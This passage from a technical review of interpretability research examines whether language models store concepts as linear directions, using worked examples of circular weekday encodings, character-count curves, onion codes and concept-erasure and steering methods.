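This is also the loss of a linear classifier with weights δ that must give h_f a positive score and h_m a negative one. The loss never reaches zero, so δ keeps growing. By an earlier theorem about gradient descent, its direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which separates the examples by the widest possible gap. Only one direction does this, and the two examples are the same for every pair of words, so all the differences become parallel.

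For instance, let h_f be (1, 0) and h_m be (0, 1), which makes (1, −1) the max-margin direction. Two differences that start at right angles then develop as follows, if the training steps are very small:

| Training time | queen − king | woman − man | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 0 |
| 1 | (2.13, −0.69) | (0.69, −2.13) | 0.59 |
| 10 | (2.86, −2.40) | (2.40, −2.86) | 0.98 |
| 100 | (4.68, −4.62) | (4.62, −4.68) | 1.00 |

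If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other, h_f − h_m approaches the same direction too. The readout vector and the steering vector for gender then point the same way. The predictions alone don't determine the angle between these two vectors, so gradient descent would be selecting one geometry over the others.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that some words have zero probability. In real text, "king" is unlikely after "She became the" but not impossible, so the best log-odds are finite and the differences would eventually stop growing. The argument then gives no reason for the differences to be exactly parallel.

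When simulations included every combination of three to seven concepts and every kind of context, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97 for both tokens and contexts. With 12 concepts and only some of the combinations and contexts, the average was 0.90 for tokens and 0.55 for contexts. Real language is more like the second case, since most combinations of concepts have no word of their own.

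Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 7B. The average difference between the final hidden states of French passages and their Spanish translations aligned best with the French-to-Spanish difference between token rows, and next best with the differences for other pairs of languages. They then compared sentences that differ in one or two words, such as "weak" and "heavy" in a sentence about a man who couldn't lift his son. The average cosine between the difference in hidden states and the difference in token rows was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. The cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so the match is real but much weaker than the near-perfect alignment in the simulations.

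Training may not lead to perfect alignment even in theory. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a small linear network on objects with two shapes and two colours. They measured alignment as the cosine between the circle-to-square vector for red objects and the one for blue objects. At the end of training, this cosine is

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

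where νₓ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets. An interaction is anything about red squares that doesn't follow from their being red and being square. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.04, the cosine ends at 0.67. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction at all.

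During training, the cosine can rise above its final value, and if the initial weights are small, it stays close to 1 for a long time. A model could therefore look perfectly linear when training stops, even though more training would make it less so. The result doesn't contradict the max-margin theorem, because this network minimises squared error and has no softmax. But it suggests that how linear the representations are depends on the data as well as the optimiser.

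### How often facts appear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied how training data affects linear representations in real models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). For 24 factual relations, they counted how often subjects and answers, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared together in the training text. They then built an affine map for each relation, as Hernandez and colleagues had done, and measured its causality, which is the success rate of edits based on the map.

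In the OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens usually had good maps already.

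Models also know frequent facts better, but one exception suggests that these maps don't simply reflect knowledge. Given five examples, OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality of the map is only 44%, so the model seems to recall these facts in a way that a single affine map doesn't capture. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

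Frequency could still be a proxy for another factor. Relations with rare pairs, such as companies and their CEOs, also tend to have many different answers, which may make them harder for one map to approximate. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered text.

They also tried to infer frequencies from linearity, using a regression on the quality of the maps and the model's accuracy and confidence. For relations not used to fit it, the regression predicted how often an answer appeared in the training text to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Without map quality, it did hardly better than guessing the average. The full regression also barely beat guessing the average when predicting how often subject and answer appeared together, partly because these counts vary less.

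A regression fitted to OLMo-7B also worked on GPT-J, where it predicted how often answers appear in the training text. It was within a factor of ten for 65% of answers, compared with 31% for guessing the average. Individual predictions could be very wrong. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

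### Patterns in word statistics

Frequency might explain when linear structure appears, but not why it is linear. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a more complete explanation for word vectors learned from counts of nearby words. It assumes that words have yes-or-no attributes that affect which words occur together.

In a simple version, give word i the number s_ik = 1 if it has attribute k and −1 if it doesn't. Compare how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose each attribute adds a_k to this logarithm if the words agree on it and subtracts a_k if they don't. The total for words i and j is then

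a₁s_i1 s_j1 + a₂s_i2 s_j2 + …,

which is the dot product of two vectors with entries √a_k s_ik and √a_k s_jk. Changing a word from male to female changes one entry by the same amount for every word, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen" exactly.

This also helps explain why the analogy still holds when researchers remove every sentence that contains both "king" and "queen". The vectors depend on how each word occurs with the whole vocabulary, so a few missing pairs have little effect.

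Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend this approach to concepts that vary continuously, such as dates. They found that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the time between them. January is to March roughly as June is to August. A table of word counts with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its principal components, so the vector for a month at time x, with the year running from −1 to 1, has the form

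(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …).

The amplitudes shrink as the frequency rises, so the first two entries dominate and the months lie roughly on a circle. Historical years don't repeat, so the same reasoning gives an open curve for them.

A linear probe can still recover the position x from such a curve by adding up waves. The first frequency accounts for 61% of the variance of x, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. So the accurate linear probes for dates that Gurnee and Tegmark reported are compatible with a curved arrangement. A map has two dimensions, so it needs many more waves for the same accuracy.

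The predictions matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and, less exactly, hidden states in Gemma 2 2B. The two world wars put kinks in the curve that represents years, because so many articles discuss them. When Karkada and colleagues replaced the counts for pairs of months with the values expected by chance, the circle remained, with the months in the right order. The use of words such as "ski" and "hurricane" also depends on the season, and adding ten highly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order.

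The proofs cover only word vectors, but a transformer also uses context. In Gemma, the representations of the months became more circular in later layers when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, which counts of word pairs can't explain.

### What later layers need

If a concept is stored along a direction, later layers can read it with a single dot product, whereas a concept stored non-linearly takes extra neurons to decode first. Training might favour linear storage because it reduces the computation needed for retrieval. Lee and colleagues trace this idea to Henighan and Olah in 2023 and call it largely speculative.

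The Othello model's linear encoding of "mine" and "yours" fits the idea, since legal moves depend on that distinction, but researchers did not predict it. A proper test would make linear retrieval harder and check whether the encoding changes. Nobody seems to have done that.

There is better evidence for a related idea, that a hidden state becomes linear in a concept because the concept helps to predict later tokens. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of artificial facts. In 99% of the texts both facts were true, and in the rest both had random answers. Recognising that the first fact is false therefore helps to predict the second answer, but by their formula it reduces the average loss by at most 0.08 bits per text.

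The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500. In a simplified version of the network, the subject of the first fact contributes a vector for its correct answer, and the stated answer contributes the negative of its vector. These cancel if the fact is true, which leaves a shorter hidden state. Normalisation divides the hidden state by its length, so the prediction for the second fact is more confident when the first fact is true. Normalisation also turns the difference in length into a difference in direction, and without it no linear probe can separate true texts from false ones.

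This is a concrete way predicting text can produce a truth direction. It is weaker evidence that linear representations form because they make information easy to retrieve, since the network benefits from the change in length and the linear direction may be a by-product.

The mechanism also requires falsehoods to cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance, but such pairs made up only 0.09% of all pairs. Llama 3 8B behaves as if it had learned such a pattern. Its probability for a correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding a truth vector at layer 11 tended to raise it. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that large models use the same mechanism.

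### Why the middle layers?

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues, like those of Park and colleagues, cover only the final hidden state, but probes and interventions usually work best in much earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of hallucination, sycophancy, refusal and other behaviours in a 28-layer model, in which both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. The truth probe for Llama 3 8B worked best at layer 11 of 32. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports that, in every model it tested, the final layer was rarely the best place to read psycholinguistic features, such as how concrete a word's meaning is. Lee and colleagues add that many of the known non-linear representations come from the final layer.

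Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different concepts. The theorems concern contrasts between possible next tokens, such as "king" and "queen", whereas most probes test for properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment. The final state at each position is used only to score the next token. Later positions read from the earlier layers through attention, so information useful only for later tokens has to be available in those layers and can disappear by the final one. In the experiment by Shai and colleagues, the final state merged some beliefs that the layers together kept distinct.

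*Where meaning lives* gives a similar explanation, that the last layers specialise in predicting tokens, but warns that the other information may still be there in a form that linear probes can't easily read. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) suggests that the first and last layers deal with the specifics of a language and the middle ones with concepts. In multilingual models, representations of different languages became more similar until about three quarters of the way through the network, then less similar.

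Steering can also work better in the middle layers because a vector added at layer 15, for example, can affect the remaining layers and, through attention, every later position. A vector added to the final state can change only the scores for the next token. Good steering results in the middle layers therefore don't show that the concept is represented more linearly there.

The theory of Yang and colleagues doesn't predict a peak in the middle. In their deep linear networks, alignment can only rise throughout or fall throughout, from the inputs to the last hidden layer. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, common non-linearities such as ReLU weaken alignment. When they removed the non-linearity from the feed-forward layer just before the final state of Gemma 4 E2B, alignment improved for all 18 pairs of languages they tested. But probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage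 point on average, and every block contains such a non-linearity, so the non-linearities don't explain why the decline comes late.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing for the same concept at every layer with both linear and non-linear probes. If both probes get worse near the end, the network has discarded the information. If only the linear probe gets worse, the network has changed the information's format. Researchers could also train otherwise identical models to predict several future tokens from the final state. If specialisation in the next token causes the decline, linear probes for properties of the text should work better in the last layers of these models.

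## Are some concepts encoded as something other than single directions?

If word statistics shape hidden states in the way Karkada and colleagues propose, the twelve months should lie roughly on a circle, which takes up two dimensions instead of one. Researchers have found such circles in language models, along with stranger encodings. These contradict different parts of the linear representation hypothesis:

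| Encoding | Example | Can a linear probe read it? | Idea it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle or helix | Weekdays, months and numbers in language models | Yes | Each concept has one direction |
| Rippled curve | Number of characters in a line of text | Yes | Each concept has one direction |
| Word bound to a role | "Dog" as subject or object | Yes, with a probe for each role | A state is an unordered sum of concepts |
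| "Onion" code | Stored sequences in small recurrent networks | No | Each concept has a fixed direction or subspace |

### Days on a clock

A concept described by two numbers can still be encoded as two features with one direction each, as a place's latitude and longitude could be. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The two coordinates of a point on the unit circle do depend on each other, since the second must be 0 if the first is 1.

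Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features by grouping similar vectors from sparse autoencoders into clusters. Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, and each formed a circle. Few other clusters were interpretable, and they don't know whether multidimensional features are rare or their method misses them.

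To see what a circle is good for, place Monday at 0 degrees and each later day a seventh of a turn further on:

| Day | Angle | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) |

"Two days later" is then a rotation by 103 degrees, or multiplication by the matrix with rows (−0.22, −0.97) and (0.97, −0.22). It sends Saturday to (1, 0), which is Monday. If the days lay along a line, no affine map could do this. The map would have to move most days forward but send Sunday back to the start of the week, and an affine map of a line either keeps all the points in order or reverses them.

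A linear probe can still identify the day. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Probes could therefore succeed for all seven days without revealing that the days lie on a circle.

The rotation is linear only for a fixed number of days. If the number comes from the prompt, the model has to multiply coordinates from two sources, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

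Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers fitted a linear map from the hidden state at "Monday" to the circle, replaced Monday's point with another day's, and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right.

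A model can use the circle to identify a day without rotating it to do calendar arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model's answer became the predicted number, or oddly that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8" into a question about months, produced February. The answer was present at the final token by layer 18, but no circle of months appeared there until layers 22 to 25.

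The addition itself does seem to use circles, though with periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) model the hidden state for a number a as a fixed matrix times nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This is a generalised helix. The term a encodes the number's size, the circle with period 10 encodes its last digit, and the circle with period 2 encodes whether it is odd. Replacing GPT-J's hidden state for a number with the fitted helix raised the logit of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full hidden state, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the correct answer's logit by 5.16 and the principal components raised it by 6.65, so a number's representation probably contains more than the helix.

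### A ring or seven spokes?

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the points between them may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the hidden state towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the time of day moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as the time of day did. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large step outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

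Prompts that leave the day uncertain between two don't produce states along the arc between them either. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed near the line from the centre to one day and moved towards the centre.

This evidence fits seven separate states better than a continuous ring. It also makes the weekday circle less of a challenge to the original hypothesis, because the circle could be described as seven directions packed into a plane. The toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues similarly stored five features as the corners of a pentagon because they had too few dimensions to give each feature its own. This description doesn't explain why the days are in calendar order, but word statistics may. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so their result may not apply to colours or other continuous concepts.

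### Counting characters along a curve

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model needs to know how many characters are in the current line, a quantity with many closely spaced values. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" still fits, but "aluminum" has to go on the next line. The model receives only tokens, so it must compute the count itself. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

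The model's average hidden states for character counts from 1 to 150 in the line lie on a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 after the first layers, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Ten features from a learned dictionary cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features in open models, with activation that rises and then falls as the count increases.

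Two interventions show that the model uses the curve to predict line breaks. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt predictions only where the next token was a line break. Within this subspace, replacing the average state for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

The model also has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines, which is represented on a separate curve. An attention head's query and key matrices rotate the two curves relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The highest cosine similarity between the curves is about 0.25 before the rotation and nearly 1 after it. The head therefore attends most to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined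 output gives a precise estimate of the space left.

The model uses curves for the intermediate steps but a linear rule to decide whether the next word fits. Near the end of the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces with little curvature, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

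### Why curving helps

On a straight line, 150 counts are either very close together or need very long vectors, and normalisation removes most differences in length. Suppose instead that all states have length 1 and the counts are spread evenly over a half circle. Now add a second circle that turns ten times as fast, and scale both so that the total length is still 1:

| Difference in count | Distance on the half circle | Distance with the faster circle added |
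|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The faster circle moves neighbouring counts seven times as far apart. It makes a full turn every 30 counts, so counts 30 apart land at the same point on it, but the slower circle still separates them. With both circles, counts 30 apart are closer together than counts 15 apart. This ripple also appears in Claude's curve, where the similarity of the counts' vectors falls and then partly recovers as the counts get further apart.

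A curved representation also lets linear readouts compute more functions. If the state encodes the character count x along a straight line, a weighted sum of its coordinates can only rise or fall steadily as x grows. If the state also contains x², a weighted sum can compute −x² + 80x, which peaks at x = 40. A neuron in the next layer could then respond to lines of text about 40 characters long. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make this argument in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*.

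A training experiment modestly supports the idea. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), training a model's hidden states towards an idealised helix gave an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 when the target was an evenly spaced line. Ordinary training on the task did better than both, with an error of 4.6 characters.

### Distance along the curve

If straight-line distance can mislead, distance along the curve may be a better guide to meaning. Modell and colleagues prove a result of this kind for representations of length 1. Let d be the difference in meaning between two values, such as the number of days between two dates. Suppose that, for nearby values, the cosine of their vectors is g(d²), where g is smooth and decreasing at 0. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for small d it is

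2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Each short step along the curve therefore has length √(−2g′(0)) · d. These lengths add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance in meaning, even if the curve bends back towards itself.

For dates in an OpenAI embedding model, the two distances correlated at 0.97. Years in GPT-2 didn't fit at first, because its representations of recent years are farther apart than those of earlier years. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 after measuring time by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On this scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times the distance from 1900 to 1909.

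The result for years is weaker than its correlation suggests, because distance along any single curve matches exactly on some scale. A match is good evidence only if researchers choose the scale in advance, and for dates the scale came from the calendar.

### Size instead of direction

In all the examples so far, the concept has a subspace of its own. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe an encoding without one in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them, so the whole sequence has to fit into one hidden state.

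The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol in every position and marked the position by the vector's size. Suppose "a" is (1, 0), "b" is (0, 1), and the scale is 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second:

| Sequence | Hidden state | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) | a |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | b |
| ba | (0.1, 1) | a |
| bb | (0, 1.1) | b |

All four states lie on a straight line, and the second symbol alternates along it, so no linear probe can read the second symbol. But a network can recover the sequence step by step. In (1, 0.1), "a" dominates, so the first symbol is "a". Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.1), so the second symbol is "b". Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because one has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

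They tested three ways to replace one symbol in the stored sequence with another. These are the shares of successful edits:

| Edit | 64 entries | 128 entries | 512 entries | 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adding a vector scaled by position | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

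The onion edit also works in large networks that have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show which encoding a network uses. The failure of both linear edits in the small networks is stronger evidence about the encoding. A probe with an extra non-linear layer also failed in the small networks, unless it removed the symbols one at a time.

Lack of space probably explains the onion code. Separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions would require 270 directions in a hidden state with 64 entries, whereas the onion code needs only 30.

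Nobody seems to have found an onion code in a large transformer. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists it only for GRUs. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suggest that large models could be under similar pressure, because these models store a huge number of features in a relatively small residual stream. Normalisation wouldn't rule out an onion code, since it preserves the relative sizes of the onion's layers. But a transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one state. An onion code also suits only information that the network needs in a fixed order.

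### Who bit whom

A plain sum of word vectors doesn't record who bit whom. A filler-role encoding, also called a tensor product representation, does so by multiplying each word's vector (the filler) by a vector for its role before adding. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The product of a filler and a role is a grid containing every product of their entries. Leaving out the verb, the sums are:

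| Sentence | Plain sum | Sum of filler-role products |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Man bites dog | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Multiplying the grid by the subject vector gives the subject, which is (1, 0), or "dog", for "dog bites man" and (0, 1), or "man", for "man bites dog". This unbinding works if no role vector is a linear combination of the others. An onion code breaks this condition because its roles are the numbers 1, 0.1 and so on, which are all multiples of each other.

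Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that neural networks encode structure in this way. They tested this on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. A linear function of the filler-role products explained over 90% of the variance in sentence vectors from three embedding models, and over 60% in the hidden states of three language models at the full stop.

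They also used the fitted encodings to construct four standard tools without training each one. Linear probes correspond to unbinding a role. Vector analogies work because replacing one subject with another always adds the same difference vector. Sparse autoencoder features correspond to pairs such as "linguist as subject". Swapping hidden states between prompts replaces a filler. The constructed tools mostly performed about as well as the usual ones.

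This explains why several linear methods work on the same states, but it is weaker evidence for shared fillers. A model could instead add up unrelated vectors, one for every word in every role. In the swapping experiments, fillers had 128 dimensions for only 82 words, which is enough for the fitted encoding to imitate any such set of vectors. A better test is to leave out some word-role pairs, such as "linguist" as object, and predict their vectors from "linguist" as subject and other words as objects. Zhang and McCoy report success in an exploratory experiment of this kind.

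### Does any of this refute the hypothesis?

Defenders, including Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, reply that one-dimensionality was never the important part of the hypothesis, and Anthropic's revised definition doesn't require it. Engels and colleagues largely agree. They call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a small subspace, but also non-linear, since that subspace is not a line. In a passage that Csordás and colleagues quote, Olah accepts that a truly non-linear encoding would send the field "back to the drawing board".

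The critics worry that such a hypothesis can be made to fit any result. The weak version was already hard to refute, and allowing more dimensions makes it harder still, because every possible encoding fits in a large enough subspace. The claim is informative only if the subspace is small and one can change the concept there without disturbing others. Engels and colleagues do impose such conditions, requiring low-dimensional, nearly perpendicular subspaces and irreducible features. They argue that this makes their version stricter than the original.

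Lee and colleagues propose defining a concept as linearly represented if an affine map can recover it. An affine map can recover the weekday from a circle and the character count from a rippled curve, so both would count as linear representations, while the onion code would not. This is odd because the survey lists weekday circles as a counterexample.

The one-direction and multidimensional views make different predictions about interventions. If a count lay along one direction, changing the state in that direction alone should change the model's count, and the other five dimensions in Claude shouldn't matter. If a curve is continuous, points between known values should act like intermediate values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), partly supports the second prediction. When the state in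 a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B was moved along the weekday curve, the answer went through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line skipped some. But when Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day. The smooth result may reflect how close the late layer is to the output.

The multidimensional view is still falsifiable, because it implies that for any concept a model uses, swapping the contents of some small, fixed subspace between two prompts should swap the concept. Small GRUs fail this test. A large transformer would fail it if researchers could show that it uses a concept and that a non-linear probe can read the concept, but no such swap worked. A failed search would be only suggestive, since it might have missed the right subspace, so the strongest case would also include a non-linear edit that succeeds, as the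 onion edit did.

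## How well can adding a vector or applying an affine map change what a model does?

Swapping part of a hidden state requires a second prompt to supply the replacement. Most attempts to control a model instead apply one fixed formula to every hidden state while the model runs. Nearly all of these formulas are affine maps, which researchers estimate from texts with and without a concept.

### Adding, removing and resetting a concept

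Let μ₊ be the average hidden state of texts that have the concept, and μ₋ the average of texts that don't. The simplest edit adds a multiple of the difference in means:

h′ = h + αs, where s = μ₊ − μ₋.

If the concept is French rather than English, setting α to 1 moves the average English state to the average French one. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that this is the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, after which no affine probe can distinguish the edited English states from French ones. But the edit adds the same vector to every state, so it pushes states that are already French past the French average.

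To remove a concept, one can project its direction out:

h′ = h − proj(h), where proj(h) = (h · s / s · s) s.

Subtracting proj(h) twice reflects the state, which is meant to swap the concept for its opposite. The swap works in both directions, even when only one is wanted. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) used a reflection to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator, and it also turned motorcycles into horses.

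Projection treats the origin as the absence of the concept, but English states may lie far from the origin along s. Affine concept editing, from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), uses the average state without the concept as its reference point:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(μ₋) + αs.

Now α sets the level of the concept instead of adding to it. The edited states have the average English level when α is 0 and the average French level when α is 1, whatever their level was before.

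Suppose French shifts a state by (2, 0) and formality shifts it by (2, 2). The table shows three ways to remove the difference between the languages. The second adds back the projection of the overall mean, (5, 2), and the third is LEACE, which also accounts for how the two entries vary together.

| Text | Original state | Projection, no shift | Projection, mean shift | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
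| Informal English | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Formal English | (5, 3) | (0, 3) | (5, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Informal French | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Formal French | (7, 3) | (0, 3) | (5, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Mean squared change | | 27 | 2 | 1 |

All three edits make the languages identical. But no real text in the example produces a state with a first entry below 3, so the purely linear edit gives the later layers states unlike any in their training. In one recurrent language model, plain projection produced nonsense text, and the affine version fixed the problem.

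### Erasing a concept from every linear probe

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average state. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output for the class's average state. If English and French texts have the same average state, the probe's average output is the same for both. For any convex loss, always giving that output results in an average loss no higher than the probe's in either language, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

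Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the states least. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − s · [s · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [s · Σ⁻¹s],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the states. The fraction is a number that determines how much of s to subtract. In the example, it subtracts (h₁ − 5) − (h₂ − 2) from the first entry. The second term allows for the fact that formal texts have a higher first entry anyway, so LEACE preserves that difference, which ordinary projection destroys.

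LEACE minimises the mean squared change under every inner product at once, so unlike ordinary projection, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Gaintseva and colleagues show that the two methods are the same if the states have mean zero and identity covariance.

The guarantee is narrower than the word "erasure" implies. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), non-linear probes may still recover the concept, and even a linear score can rank the classes. If a linear probe gives three English texts scores of −1, −1 and 2, and every French text a score of 0, both languages average 0, but a random French text scores higher than a random English one two times out of three.

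The LEACE study tested whether models rely on grammatical categories such as noun and verb by erasing linear information about them from the input to every layer. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. An older method without the mean shift or the covariance correction raised the error to 3.24, so imprecise erasure can make a concept look more important than it is.

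LEACE has this problem too. Using it to remove grammatical categories from Pythia 6.9B raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that guessing from word frequencies alone would give. Losing grammatical categories shouldn't make a model do worse than ignoring the context completely, so the edits probably did other damage.

### Matching the spread, or changing the output words

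Adding s matches the averages of two groups but leaves their spread unchanged. *Representation Surgery* also derives an affine map that matches both:

h′ = μ₊ + A(h − μ₋), with A = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2),

where Σ₋ and Σ₊ are the covariances of the two groups. In one dimension, A is the ratio of their standard deviations. If French states vary three times as much as English ones, the map triples each state's distance from the mean. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that if the covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map just adds s. Difference-in-means steering therefore implicitly assumes equal spread.

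MidSteer uses covariances to replace one concept with another without also replacing the second with the first. Using it to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while a rating of answers on unrelated subjects stayed at about 8.5 out of 10. Plain steering hardly changed the toxicity score at a moderate strength. At a higher strength, the score was 0.380 and the rating fell to 3.11.

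One can also leave the hidden states alone and edit the output matrix. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replaced each token's row w by w + εMw, where M is a learned matrix and ε sets the strength. Since

(w + εMw) · h = w · (h + εMᵀh),

this is equivalent to a linear edit of the final hidden state. The added vector, εMᵀh, depends on the context, whereas adding a fixed vector changes each token's logit by the same amount everywhere.

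In tests on GPT-2, steering with the learned matrix raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to 91%, and reversing the sign of ε lowered it to 8%. A fixed adjustment to each token's score reached 86%, but its text had a perplexity of 99, compared with 41 for the learned matrix and 29 without steering. GPT-2 is an old model, but the algebra applies to any model with the usual output step.

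### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

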